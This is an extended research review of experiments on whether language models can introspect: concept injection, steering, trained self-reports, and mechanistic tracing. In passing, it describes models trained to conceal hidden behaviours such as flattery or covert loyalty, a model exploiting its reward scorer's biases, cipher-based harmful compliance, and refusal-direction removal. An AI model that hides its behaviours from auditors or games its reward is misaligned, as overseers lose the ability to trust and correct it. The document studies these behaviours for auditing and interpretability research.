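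This may partly depend on how a model understands the question. The prompt did plant a concept, and the models had no other way to report this. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, manipulation of the prompt. In their main version, Llama 70B performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen3 32B mostly chose "nothing". The table shows Llama 70B's answers to another wording, which presents the experiment as a conversation.

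| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Pushed a concept in the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because, after a real injection, the model attributed what it detected to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. That is a fair criticism, but the answers do contain some information about the source. Llama reported an injection more than twice as often after a real injection as after a pushy prompt, mostly because it detected something on far more of the injection trials. When it detected something, it chose "injection" 52% of the time after an injection and 38% of the time after a pushy prompt. Results also varied a lot between concepts.

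The bottom row is the strangest because Llama answered "nothing" on more than half of these trials, even though a model needs no access to its activations to see that a prompt full of sentences about apples is meant to make it talk about apples. Some of the failure must therefore come from not understanding the task, or not connecting the text with the options. A model that fails in either way is a poor test of whether models could use introspection to tell the sources apart.

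The layer at which the vector is injected may also matter. In the main version, Llama 70B did best with injections at layer 2 of 80, where the activations are still close to the vectors for individual words. An injection there may affect the rest of the network much as a change in the text would. Singh and colleagues also tested layers up to the last, but at the same strengths. Because activations usually grow with depth, the same vector is a weaker perturbation in later layers.

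Singh and colleagues also concede that telling sources apart is not the same as having a second-order representation, so even a model that passed their test with three options would not have shown that it has one. A system could represent what is in its own states without knowing how it got there, as someone can notice a tune running through their head without knowing whether they have just overheard it. A model could also report injections correctly without representing its states as states, as with the rule for oversized activations. The failures count against a narrower claim, that these models' reports track interventions on their activations.

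For the broader claim, Singh and colleagues would look for a signal that behaves as its supposed content requires. If a feature means "my processing is abnormal", it should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and other parts of the network should use it, for example to make the model hedge its answers. Researchers should also be able to separate the feature from the cue that triggers it. If they suspect the cue is unusually large activations, they could create large activations without an injection, then inject without changing activation size, and see whether the feature follows the injection or the size.

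### A route around the state

Causal bypassing occurs when an intervention produces a correct report without acting through the reported state. Morris and Plunkett thought Lindsey's detection question avoided this problem, because they saw no way for a vector such as "all caps" to cause a report of an injection except through the altered state. They did not make the same argument about naming the injected concept.

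A commenter called Derek suggested how a steering vector might make a model claim to detect a thought without detecting one. Suppose a playwright will win a $1,000 bet by working the word "aardvark" naturally into a play. The play is about Wilder Penfield, a neuroscientist who electrically stimulated patients' brains, and in one scene Penfield asks a patient whether they feel anything. The playwright, who has not seen an aardvark, makes the patient say yes, they see an aardvark. The "yes" comes first only because the aardvark needs an introduction. Like the bet, a steering vector could incline the model to bring up oceans soon, and claiming to detect a thought is a natural way to lead up to them.

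Morris and Plunkett accepted the point and added a note to their post saying that the detection question might not avoid causal bypassing after all. Lindsey responded by running the version of his prompt that lets the model talk about a concept even if it detects nothing, and got similar results. Derek considered this decent evidence for Lindsey's interpretation but still thought that something subtler than introspection could be producing the answers.

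The discussion also produced an idea for a stronger test, in which the researcher tells the model that the injected thoughts are about one concept while injecting another. If injecting the concept of oceans only makes a model more likely to bring up oceans, the model should tend to say no when asked about masquerades. The mismatched trials on the 14 open models came close to this test, and those models were as likely to say yes when the concepts differed as when they matched. That counts against both concept-specific introspection and the playwright explanation.

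If a model claimed to detect a thought only in order to talk about the injected concept, it should go on to name that concept. Qwen usually claimed a detection and then named something else, such as "apple", which suggests that its "yes" was a response to the disturbance itself. For open models, then, the evidence for content-agnostic detection weakens this rival explanation but supports another, that the model is reacting to a disturbance. Claude's successful trials are harder to judge because the model named the right concept in all of them.

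Whether a response to the disturbance bypasses the state depends on which state the model is reporting. If the model reports "a thought about bread", and any vector of that size would have produced the same report, the report doesn't depend on the thought. If it reports only that something is unusual, and the unusual activity causes the report, the response doesn't bypass the state. Morris and Plunkett say that the precision of the interventions ultimately limits tests of introspection. An ideal intervention would change one state and affect everything else only through that state, but current steering vectors are far from doing this.

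### Replication across many models

Most of these critics tested only a few models, and results often changed with the model and the wording of the prompt. Shiller, writing in December 2026 for Eleos AI, an organisation that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, reran the experiments on a wide range of models to see how much the rival explanations could together account for. He concludes that these explanations generally undermine the case for introspection, though he thinks a definite answer is not yet possible.

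Shiller also examined how correct answers relate to denials that come from a model's identity as an AI. Such denials can hide an ability, but they can also make a model seem to have one it lacks. A trained denial by itself keeps false alarms near zero. It also gives the model a confident "no", which a drift towards uncertainty would move most, so any disturbance that weakened the denial would look like detection.

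His verdict depends partly on where he puts the burden of proof. He assumes that nobody should expect current training methods to produce introspection by default, so a simpler explanation that covers most of the results is enough to make him doubt the rest. Someone who expected large models to develop some self-monitoring could find the same data inconclusive.

Shiller thinks the most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only the leading companies can test directly. Results from open models may not carry over to them, and the two are hard to compare. The Claude model Lindsey tested succeeded in about 20% of trials, where success meant both detecting the injection and naming the concept. Singh and colleagues' figures for Llama 70B count detection alone. They remark that, taken at face value, the results would make Llama a much better introspector than Claude.

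Researchers at Anthropic could run most of the missing controls. Lindsey reported Claude's written answers to factual questions, but not the logits behind them. He also didn't ask Claude whether another model had received a thought, or test what happens when a concept is introduced through the prompt alone. A list of the wrong concepts Claude names would help show whether it has a default wrong guess, such as "apple".

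## Training models to report or deny inner states

Nobody had trained the open models in the injection experiments to report injections, so some of their failures may reflect a lack of training. Several groups have since trained models to report them. A high score on the trained task is weak evidence of introspection by itself, because the model could have learned a narrow skill, such as answering one kind of vector with one kind of word. A model with a general ability to read its own states should also do better on tasks left out of the training. Perez and Long relied on this when they proposed training on checkable questions. Success on an untrained task is stronger evidence of the general ability when the task differs more from the training.

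### Locating an altered sentence

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained models to find the one altered sentence among ten, using examples made from each model's own altered processing. They drew neutral sentences from a pool of 100 and added a concept vector to the activations on one of them. The model read the sentences and the start of a reply claiming to have detected an injected thought. Training then minimized

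$$-\log p(i \mid \text{prompt})$$

where $i$ is the number of the altered sentence. The text gives no clue to $i$, so the model can learn the answer only from its activations. The strength and layer of the injection varied from example to example, and the researchers tested the model on 50 concepts they had kept out of training.

They also tested the trained models on comparing injection strengths, a task they had left out of training. The table shows averages over all the layers and strengths they tested, so the 8B model's figures are far below its performance at its best setting.

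| Before → after training | Locating the sentence (chance 10%) | Comparing strengths, untrained (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% → 60.6% | 30.2% → 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% → 34.7% | 41.6% → 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% → 28.3% | 44.1% → 48.1% |

Hahami and colleagues report a rise from 30.2% to 52.2% on the untrained task and call it generalization. The 52.2% comes from another version of the training, in which the 1B model also learned to name the concept (and located the sentence 55.5% of the time). In both versions, the model ended up at about chance.

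The starting score of 30.2% is oddly low. Because the researchers swap the strengths within each pair, a model that ignored the injections would score exactly 50%. Before training, the model must therefore have chosen the more weakly altered sentence more often than not. Training that only removed this tendency would still have raised the score to 50%.

One result does suggest some transfer, at least at certain settings. At its best combination of layer and strengths, the 1B model compared the injections correctly every time after training, whereas its best accuracy before training was 49.9%. The larger models add little evidence because they had already reached 100% at their best settings before training.

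Even this would be transfer across only a small distribution shift, because both tasks use the same pool of sentences and the same kind of vector, and both ask for a sentence number. A model that had learned to give the number of whichever sentence stands out most should do well on both, so the poor average is rather surprising.

Varying the training helped considerably. When the researchers always injected at the same layer, the 1B model located only 28.2% of the altered sentences. When they trained it on random noise instead of concept vectors, it located 14.9%, so training on noise didn't teach it to notice disturbances in general. The corresponding result for the 8B model is less certain because the main text gives 16.8% and the appendix gives 10.0%.

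### Detecting a concept, naming it and using it

In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman tested transfer to less similar tasks. They trained two adapters for Gemma 3 27B. One learned only to report whether a concept was present, and the other also learned to name it.

Their set-up avoids several problems with the original injection test. They injected vectors at natural strength and only while the model read the prompt, and they asked about detection and naming in separate questions. They also varied the required answers, so that a push towards "yes" would not help. In one prompt, for example, the model had to answer "east" if there was an injection and "west" if there was none. They recalculated the vectors every 50 training steps because training changes the weights, and the old vector for "car" might no longer represent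 cars.

On 50 new concepts, both adapters detected every injection without a false alarm. The untrained model, told to answer briefly, reported 37.2% of injections but also claimed one on 75.4% of trials without an injection. The second adapter named the right concept on 84.6% of trials with an injection, and some of its errors were close, such as "perspicuity" for "perception".

The adapter trained only on detection barely improved at naming the injected concepts, with 2.6% named compared with none for the untrained model. Lederman and Mahowald had already found that untrained models can detect an injection without being able to identify it.

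This adapter's answers on trials with nothing injected seem to me more telling. When asked whether there was an injection, it never raised a false alarm. The naming questions also told the model what to say if there was no concept, but it gave that answer only 50.6% of the time, about the same as the untrained model. Its perfect detection did not carry over to a different question about the same fact, which looks much more like a skill tied to a type of question than a general awareness of injections.

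Thompson and colleagues ran two further tests in which the model had to do something with a concept. The first repeated Lindsey's test of mental control, which compares a model's activations when it is told to think about a given word and when it is told not to. Detection training slightly increased the instruction's effect (p = 0.12) and naming training slightly reduced it (p = 0.06), but neither change was statistically significant.

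In the second, they injected a concept and told the model to say whether it was living or nonliving, where one might find it, or what its opposite was, without naming the concept itself. They tried six concepts for each question. Nearly every answer to the first question was "living", including the answers for "concrete" and "spears". The adapter trained on naming often just named the concept. It answered "Popes" when asked whether popes are living, and gave "champions" as the opposite of champions.

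Thompson and colleagues conclude that detecting and naming injections may have little to do with the kind of self-model they are interested in, which some theories of consciousness require. They suggest that introspection in people probably developed from a need to control attention, so they expected a real self-model to improve control.

### How far the untrained tasks are from the training

Some of these failures are stronger evidence against introspective access than others. Naming is the untrained task closest to detection, because the model is in the same state and only the question differs. Failure at naming is therefore good evidence that detection training taught the model something narrow.

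Controlling a state is a different task from reporting it, since a person can notice hunger without being able to stop it. The result matters for a theory on which self-models exist to control attention, but it provides little evidence about whether the model's reports depend on its states.

The questions about categories are also hard because the model has to work out what the concept is and then classify it without writing it down. Weak two-step reasoning could explain the failure, as it may have for GPT-3.5 in self-prediction. The answer "Popes" also shows that the concept was available to the model. The model may have answered with a name out of habit, since training had rewarded it for answering questions about injections that way.

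To separate these explanations, the researchers could run a control in which they write the word "popes" in the prompt, inject nothing, and ask the trained model whether the concept is living. If it still answered "Popes", training would have damaged its ability to answer, and the test would not provide evidence about introspection. The researchers could also use a larger sample, because with six concepts per question they could detect only a large improvement.

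### A detector for one family of vectors

An experimenter can also change the injected vectors instead of the questions. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. Training raised the detection rate of the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, from 7.9% of injections to 95.5%, and it named 71.2% of the concepts. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% of injections. None of the models reported an injection when there was none.

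They then made vectors by methods not used in training and scaled them all to the same average length. Gemma 2 9B detected 64% to 96% of the vectors from methods whose results closely resembled the training vectors (cosine similarities of about 0.7 or more), but at most 9% when the similarity was below 0.3. The model had evidently learned to recognize certain directions rather than alterations in general.

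The mathematics of detection helps explain this. Suppose that a model's activations $h$ vary from prompt to prompt around an average $\mu$, with covariance $\Sigma$ (a table of how much the activations vary and how far they vary together). If the variation follows a normal distribution, the best possible detector for an added vector $v$ computes

$$s = v^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)$$

and reports an injection whenever $s$ is above a threshold. This is just a weighted sum that compares the activations with a template. How well it works for an injection of strength $\alpha$ depends on the ratio of signal to noise, $\alpha\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$. Detection should therefore rise sharply once the injection is strong enough, and in Gemma 2 9B it rose from 0% at strength 0.5 to 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2.

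Nothing in that sum represents a state as the model's own. A model could therefore get a near-perfect detection score with a rule almost as simple as the rule for oversized activations that Singh and colleagues worried about. Naming the concept would take only a set of such templates, one for each concept.

Some of the narrowness probably came from the choice of training examples, though. In one out of eight examples, Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected random noise and trained the model to report no injection. A model trained this way may well report no injection for other unfamiliar directions too. Their result shows that training can produce a narrow detector, but a more varied set of examples might produce a broader one.

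Detecting the vectors also didn't help the models resist them. Steering models towards wrong answers to factual questions succeeded more often after the training than before it. For Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, the success rate rose from 21.2% to 34.8%. The increase is partly an artefact, because strong steering made the untrained models write gibberish, which didn't count as the intended wrong answer.

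The training also badly damaged the models. Gemma's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1%. Singh and colleagues would require other parts of the network to use the detection signal. There is no sign of this, but nobody trained the models to use it, and models this damaged are poor subjects for the test.

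### One adapter for many altered models

The widest transfer comes from training models to report learned behaviours instead of injected concepts. Shenoy and colleagues made nearly 700 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. One mentioned tidal pools in any context, another introduced errors when asked to fix spelling, and another downplayed fire risks. They then trained a single "introspection adapter" to make any of these versions describe its own behaviour.

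If $M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ the adapter that produces behaviour $i$, and $A$ the introspection adapter, training minimizes the average of

$$-\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(d_i \mid q)$$

where $\oplus$ means adding an adapter, $q$ is a general question such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and $d_i$ is a correct description of the behaviour. Only $A$ changes during this training. A second stage taught it to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones. The main adapter used six of the eight categories of behaviour.

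The questions and the introspection adapter are the same for every version, so information about which description is right can come only from $\Delta_i$. If the model's descriptions of new versions are correct more often than chance, they depend on the altered weights.

The researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained not to confess hidden behaviours such as flattery or covert loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. When the agent used the introspection adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter itself produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

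It also worked on some quite different models:

- **Coded requests.** Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. Using the adapter's answers, the researchers identified the behaviour at least once in seven of them, although the adapter never mentioned the cipher.
- **Many behaviours with one aim.** One model had learned to exploit 52 biases of the system that scored its answers. The adapter got it to admit 16 of them, compared with 2 without the adapter, but never the overall aim of getting a high score.
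- **Behaviour present from the start.** When a hidden behaviour was already in the model on which they trained the adapter, 8% to 10% of answers described it. The rate was 22% to 26% when they added the behaviour afterwards, and zero without an adapter.

The last result is the most relevant to generality. An adapter that had only learned to describe departures from the original model should have missed behaviours that were present throughout its training. The adapter still detected some of them, though less reliably.

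Shenoy and colleagues also report that the adapter has a high rate of false positives, especially on the original model, and that the behaviours it invents tend to come from its training examples. This is learned self-description, produced by training that was meant to replace it. When the researchers included models with harmless roles in the training, the adapter's average success rate at describing misaligned AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%, probably because it had learned to expect harmless behaviour.

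Even a very small adapter works to some extent. In Qwen3 14B, adding a single fixed vector at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. Shenoy and colleagues infer that the information was already in the model and that the adapter mostly helps the model report it. That seems right, since one vector can hardly contain descriptions of hundreds of behaviours.

But causal bypassing is possible here too, because the adapter might retrieve a description that the fine-tuning stored along with the behaviour. The researchers removed some explicit references to the behaviours from their training examples to make this less likely. They had less control over AuditBench, where some models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents. If those documents describe the behaviour, a correct report may only repeat them.

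Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their method produces introspection in the strict sense used by Binder and colleagues, and say that this remains to be tested. The next-best tool, which scored 53%, used only the model's inputs and outputs, so its score is a rough estimate of how well an outsider could do. A stricter test would be to train an outside model on the same descriptions, show it samples of each altered model's behaviour, and check whether it could describe new altered models as well as they describe themselves.

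### Teaching a model that it has no inner states

The AuditBench models show that training a model to deny a behaviour can hide information about it without removing that information, since the adapter revealed behaviours the models had never reported under direct questioning.

The logits show how this can happen. Let $x$ be 1 when a model is in some state and 0 when it isn't, and suppose that the gap between its logits for "yes" and "no" is

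$$L = b + s\,x$$

Here $b$ is how readily the model claims the state, whether or not the state is present, and $s$ is how much the state itself changes the answer. Training a model to deny a state lowers $b$, and training it to claim one raises $b$. Only $s$ reflects introspective access. The table gives the probability of "yes" for three hypothetical models.

| | State absent | State present |
|---|---|---|
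| Access and a trained denial ($b=-9$, $s=6$) | 0.01% | 4.7% |
| Access and mild caution ($b=-3$, $s=6$) | 4.7% | 95.3% |
| No access and a trained claim ($b=3$, $s=0$) | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The first two models have equal introspective access, but someone who only read their answers would credit only the second with it. The third model has no access, yet it would score very well on a test that always put it in the state before asking. Only trials without the state would show that it lacks access.

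Measuring $s$ is harder than this suggests, because training a model to deny a state might also weaken the connection between the state and the answer, which would lower $s$. A positive $s$ also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has introspective access, since Shiller found that denials can make a model appear to have an ability it lacks.

In *Kimi's Room (Preliminary Results)*, Kalfus (2026) convinced two open models, Qwen3-32B and Kimi K2.6, that they could not feel emotion. He then steered their activations with an emotion vector and asked whether they had felt anything. He used two ways of convincing them.

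The first was a 975-word argument that language models cannot feel emotion. Each model wrote a reply agreeing with it, and Kalfus kept that reply in the conversation for the tests. The second was fine-tuning, which he tried only on Qwen. He collected 1,200 answers that Qwen wrote with the argument in its prompt, then trained Qwen to give those answers without the argument.

Before asking the model about emotion, Kalfus asked an unrelated question, such as how a doorknob latch works, and supplied a fixed answer. While the model processed that answer, he injected an emotion vector, a control vector or nothing. The injection ended before the model answered the question about emotion, so it couldn't directly add emotional words to the reply. Traces in the cache could still have made such words more likely, as in the experiments by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues.

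The design can estimate $s$ by comparing the model's answers under an emotion vector with its answers under a control vector. If the difference persisted in a model that had learned to deny emotion, the learned denial would not fully explain its answers. If the difference vanished, learning to deny emotion might have either hidden or destroyed the model's introspective access, and the answers alone could not show which.

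Kalfus controlled well for fine-tuning by training another copy of Qwen in the same way on an argument that it cannot count letters. This separates the effect of denying emotion from the effect of learning to deny some ability. His control for the written argument is weaker because he just left the argument out, so any difference could come from the 975 extra words in the prompt. An equally long argument about something else would have been a fairer comparison. Kalfus calls the work preliminary and says it is not evidence for or against consciousness in language models.

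A denial may also depend on how the researcher words the question. *The Introspection Gap* (2026), a small experiment on a personal blog, steered Qwen3-8B towards anger or disgust. The steering changed what the model wrote, but when asked directly, the model rated the emotion at zero. It reported the emotion when the question was worded differently. The new wording might have got around a trained denial, or it might have prompted emotional language that the steering was already making likely. Asking Qwen, in both wordings, to rate an emotion it wasn't steered towards would help distinguish these explanations.

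## Tracing the path from internal state to report

When a model's self-report changes along with its behaviour, the answers alone can't rule out causal bypassing, because they don't show how the change reached the report. A report that draws on the disposition should differ inside the network from one that bypasses it. To look for this difference, researchers can switch off part of a network, or copy activations from one run into another, and check whether behaviour and report change together. Singh and colleagues draw a parallel with research on animals. Behavioural evidence that animals monitor their own uncertainty could also be explained without self-monitoring, and progress eventually required evidence from both behaviour and the brain. Language models are easier to study because researchers can observe all of their internal computations.

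### Choices that change before reports

Atkinson and colleagues reserve the word "introspection" for self-reports that are both accurate and grounded. They looked for grounding in the set-up devised by Plunkett and colleagues, in which a model learns fictitious characters' random preferences from choices alone. One character is Gregor Samsa, who is shopping for a washing machine. Before weighting an attribute, the researchers put its value $x_i$ on a scale from 0 to 1:

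$$\frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

Here $a_i^{\min}$ and $a_i^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values that attribute $i$ can take. For example, if noise can range from 30 to 70 decibels, a machine at 40 decibels scores 0.25, and a weight of −100 lowers its total by 25 points.

The researchers compared three sets of weights for each character. The target weights $p$ generated the training examples. The behavioural weights $\hat{p}$ are the ones that best explain the trained model's own choices. The reported weights $\tilde{p}$ are an average of 24 self-reports, each from a separate conversation. Two correlations summarize the results:

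$$\text{decision performance} = \text{corr}(\hat{p}, p), \qquad \text{faithfulness} = \text{corr}(\hat{p}, \tilde{p})$$

A model that had learned the wrong weights but described them correctly would score low on decision performance and high on faithfulness.

The main model, Qwen3-32B, was trained only on choices, and it could choose as Gregor Samsa would well before it could state what he wanted. At checkpoint 1000, a copy saved early in training, its decision performance was 0.82 and its faithfulness about 0.25. By checkpoint 3000, decision performance had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83.

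Faithfulness was moderate before fine-tuning, probably because common sense shaped both the choices and the reports. Training on random preferences then changed the choices first, so at checkpoint 1000 the model resembled one with an outdated stored description. The dip in faithfulness was much smaller when the researchers let the model reason in writing during the test, so the early checkpoint may have been able to work out preferences that it couldn't state directly. They evaluated only one training run this way.

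The delay isn't universal. In Google's Gemma-4 models, faithfulness either rose with decision performance or stayed low. Only some of the 15 training configurations reached both decision performance of at least 0.9 and faithfulness of at least 0.8, and all of those used the 31-billion-parameter model.

### Where the network stores the preferences

Fine-tuning had added a small adapter to each of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers. Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapters from a growing block of layers, starting from either end of the network, and recorded when the choices and reports stopped matching the target weights. The crucial layers were five or six layers earlier at checkpoint 3000 than at checkpoint 1000. They suspect that reports become accurate once the preferences are in early enough layers for the model to verbalize them using mechanisms it already had, but they don't know why the preferences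 move to earlier layers.

The two checkpoints also differ in how long they trained, so the researchers tested the idea by controlling which layers could change during training. Qwen3-14B failed to report its preferences when all 40 of its layers could change, but its reports became markedly more faithful when only the first 10, 15 or 20 could. When only later layers could change, faithfulness was about zero or negative, so training fewer layers was not enough by itself.

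This seems the most persuasive result in the paper, because the training task was the same and only where the model could store what it learned was different. Still, a separate description of Gregor Samsa's tastes might also need to be in an early layer before the model could put it into words, so the location of the preferences doesn't show that the choices and the reports use the same information.

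### Do choices and reports use the same parts?

To test this, the researchers trained pairs of small adapters, each pair on a single new character. One adapter in each pair was added to a frozen copy of checkpoint 1000 and the other to a frozen copy of checkpoint 3000. Both checkpoints could already do the task, so the new adapters needed to store little besides the character's preferences. The researchers kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but faithfulness was below 0.3 on the early checkpoint and above 0.9 on the late one.

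They then used attribution patching, a way of estimating how much each part of a network contributes to an answer without removing the parts one at a time. They turned each adapter up from off to full strength in $K = 7$ steps. Let $L$ measure how far the model's answer is from the one it gives at full strength. For a component whose output at step $k$ is $\delta_k$, the score is

$$a = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \delta_k\,\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta}\right|_{k}$$

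The derivative estimates how much a small change in the component's output would change $L$. The most important components have the most negative scores, because they do the most to bring the answer to its final form.

Each adapter received one list of importance scores for choosing and another for writing the numbers in its self-reports. The adapter's attribution similarity is the cosine similarity of the two lists. With three components, scores of (3, 1, 0) for choosing and (2, 2, 0) for reporting would give 0.89. Changing the reporting scores to (0, 1, 3) would lower the similarity to 0.10.

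The average was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.16 to 0.36). Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the faithful models, but on layer 49 in the unfaithful ones, which fits the idea that the unfaithful models' preferences took effect too late to influence their reports.

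Attribution scores are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues checked them by intervening. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Unfaithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times as many matrices as faithful ones to recover the same share of the effect.

This is good evidence that choices and reports have a common cause in the faithful models. It also makes the worry about stored facts less serious. If the model stored "Gregor Samsa dislikes noise" and used that fact both to choose a washing machine and to describe his preferences, the report would depend on what drives the choice rather than bypass it.

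The score is less useful for judging a single model. It varied more among the faithful models (standard deviation 0.26) than among the unfaithful ones (0.10). If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen faithful model would score higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one only about 82% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are accurate but ungrounded.

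The comparison is also confounded, because every faithful model was built on the late checkpoint and every unfaithful one on the early checkpoint. The score might therefore reflect some other effect of longer training. To address this, the researchers compared 100 characters within checkpoint 1000. Characters with higher attribution similarity tended to have more faithful reports, which the researchers call "a sign of life", but the correlation was only 0.197, with a confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375.

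If the method worked outside this simple setting, it could help with reports that nobody can check, because it doesn't require anyone to understand what the report means.

### Reversed reports and borrowed preferences

The Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose well, but their faithfulness scores were negative, so they tended to report the reverse of their preferences. Because the target weights are random, a model that fell back on common sense should score about zero on average. A truly reversed report would therefore contain information about the learned weights, and could be grounded without being accurate.

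Atkinson and colleagues don't explain the reversal, though they note that Qwen3-14B showed a similar pattern when its later layers could change. The reversal could be partly a coincidence. All the models learned the same characters, and this experiment tested them on a fixed sample of 32. If common-sense guesses about those characters happened to correlate negatively with their random weights, every model that relied on such guesses would score below zero. Comparing the original models' reports with the target weights would test this.

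A different objection is that the model is describing Gregor Samsa's preferences instead of its own. The prompts tell it to imagine being a character, and the self-report prompt asks how heavily "you believe you weighted" each attribute. The model makes no visible decision in that conversation, so the question is about a disposition. The model might be answering the way a person would describe what a close friend looks for in a hotel, which requires no introspection.

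But your friend has preferences whether or not you know them. Gregor Samsa had no preferences about washing machines until the researchers drew his weights at random, and those preferences describe only how the model chooses when it plays him. The answer is therefore a self-report in the sense that it describes the model's own dispositions. It may not be one in the stronger sense, which requires the model to represent the preferences as its own.

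To investigate the stronger sense, researchers could ask the model "What does Gregor Samsa want in a washing machine?" and "How did you weigh the options?", then compare the answers and the components that produce them. If the answers and components were the same for both questions, the model would probably be retrieving a fact about a character, even though that fact also controls its behaviour.

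### How Gemma detects an injected concept

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a similar search for the path from an injected concept to the model's claim to have detected it. The researchers mainly studied Gemma 3 27B and usually injected the concept at layer 37 of 62. The model detected about 38% of injections on average across 500 concepts, ranging from 100% for garlic to 0% for silk.

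The model never reported an injected thought on the main control trials, but this result depended on the trial number in the prompt. The researchers used numbers from 1 to 10. Some numbers outside this range led the model to report thoughts that nobody had injected, and "Trial 30" reliably made it report a thought about apples.

Detecting an injection and naming the concept depended on mostly different parts of the network. Detection worked best when the researchers injected the concept in the middle layers. Naming improved when they injected it closer to the output, where the vector affects the wording more directly.

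Each layer of a transformer has attention heads and an MLP, which processes the information at each word. No single attention head was important for detection, and the MLP at layer 45 was the most important component. When the researchers replaced its output with its average output from runs without an injection, detection fell from 39.0% to 24.2%. It was also the only component that substantially raised detection when they copied its activations from an injected run into an ordinary one.

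To look inside the MLPs, the researchers used transcoders, which break an MLP's computation into features that tend to respond to particular kinds of text. Two groups of features seemed to carry out detection:

- **Gates** push the model towards answering "No". They are most active without an injection and become less active when the researchers either add or subtract a concept vector.
- **Evidence carriers** become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms for "granite", while others respond to interjections and changes of topic.

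An injection therefore activates evidence carriers, the carriers suppress the gates, and the model stops giving its default answer of "No". The researchers tested this by resetting features to the values they have without an injection. To study how the model names the injected concept, they wrote the claim of detection themselves and let the model supply the concept.

| Features reset | Detection | Naming |
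|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 gates | 39.5% → 10.1% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| 441,000 evidence carriers | 38.6% → 13.8% | 57.7% → 38.3% |

Resetting a small number of gates removed most of the model's ability to detect injections but left much of its ability to name them. This provides a mechanistic explanation for Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models can detect an injection without identifying what was injected. There are so many evidence carriers that no small group of them has much effect.

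### What post-training contributes

Gemma's base model reported an injected thought on 42.3% of trials where none had been injected, and about as often on trials where one had. The most prominent gate was also much weaker in the base model. To find out which stage of post-training accounts for the difference, the researchers tested public versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from each stage.

The version that had learned to imitate example answers still raised many false alarms. Good discrimination first appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers then gave the imitation-trained version several kinds of further training:

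| Further training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Imitating the preferred answers | −13.5 points |
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 points |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 points |

The training pairs covered ordinary subjects such as maths, code and following instructions, and training on any one subject produced some discrimination. So detection did not require training on reports about injections. The researchers don't know how DPO produces the ability. Perhaps it gives the model a firm default of "No", which an injection then disturbs. That would fit well with both the gates and Shiller's warning that a trained denial can make a model appear to have an ability it lacks.

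Refusal is a separate obstacle. Removing Gemma's refusal direction greatly increased detection and raised the share of trials on which it both detected and correctly named the concept from 4.6% to 24.1%. The gates still behaved much the same way. A simpler version of the procedure improved discrimination in all five models tested, by 14.6 to 58.2 percentage points at the best settings. Removing a random direction usually did not help.

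The researchers also trained a single vector that is always on. It increased detection of new injected concepts by 74.7 percentage points without causing false alarms, but it did not improve the model's self-knowledge in general. The model became worse at recognizing answers that someone else had written for it, with detection falling from 36.3% to 16.1%. It also became less likely to mention hints that had changed its answers, and its replies were often about half as long.

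### More than a push towards "yes"

Injections do not seem to work only because some concept vectors point along a single direction that makes the model say "yes". If they did, reversing a vector should reverse its effect, so a vector and its opposite could not both produce a detection. The researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between them in both directions. Both directions produced detections in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs, compared with 3.2% for pairs of concepts the model seldom detected.

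They also found the direction that separates the averages of the two groups of concepts. When they replaced easily detected concepts' values along this direction with values from the other group, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they kept the original values along this direction and swapped everything else, it fell to 44.4%. This direction therefore matters a good deal but can't explain detection on its own. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly promote "yes" had no meaningful effect on detection.

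The researchers conclude that their findings are hard to reconcile with a general bias towards answering "yes". The findings rule out a simple linear push towards "yes", but not a general weakening of "no". The gates also respond to ordinary text in which someone answers "no" or "can't say no", so they don't seem to be specific to questions about the model's own state. If injection suppresses them, it might weaken other negative answers too.

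The effect may also be partly a change of tone. Steering the model along the direction that separates the two groups made its replies more enthusiastic and assertive. Its successful detections often had the same tone, as when it responded to an injection of "chocolate" with "Oh... oh wow. Okay. Yes. I detect something."

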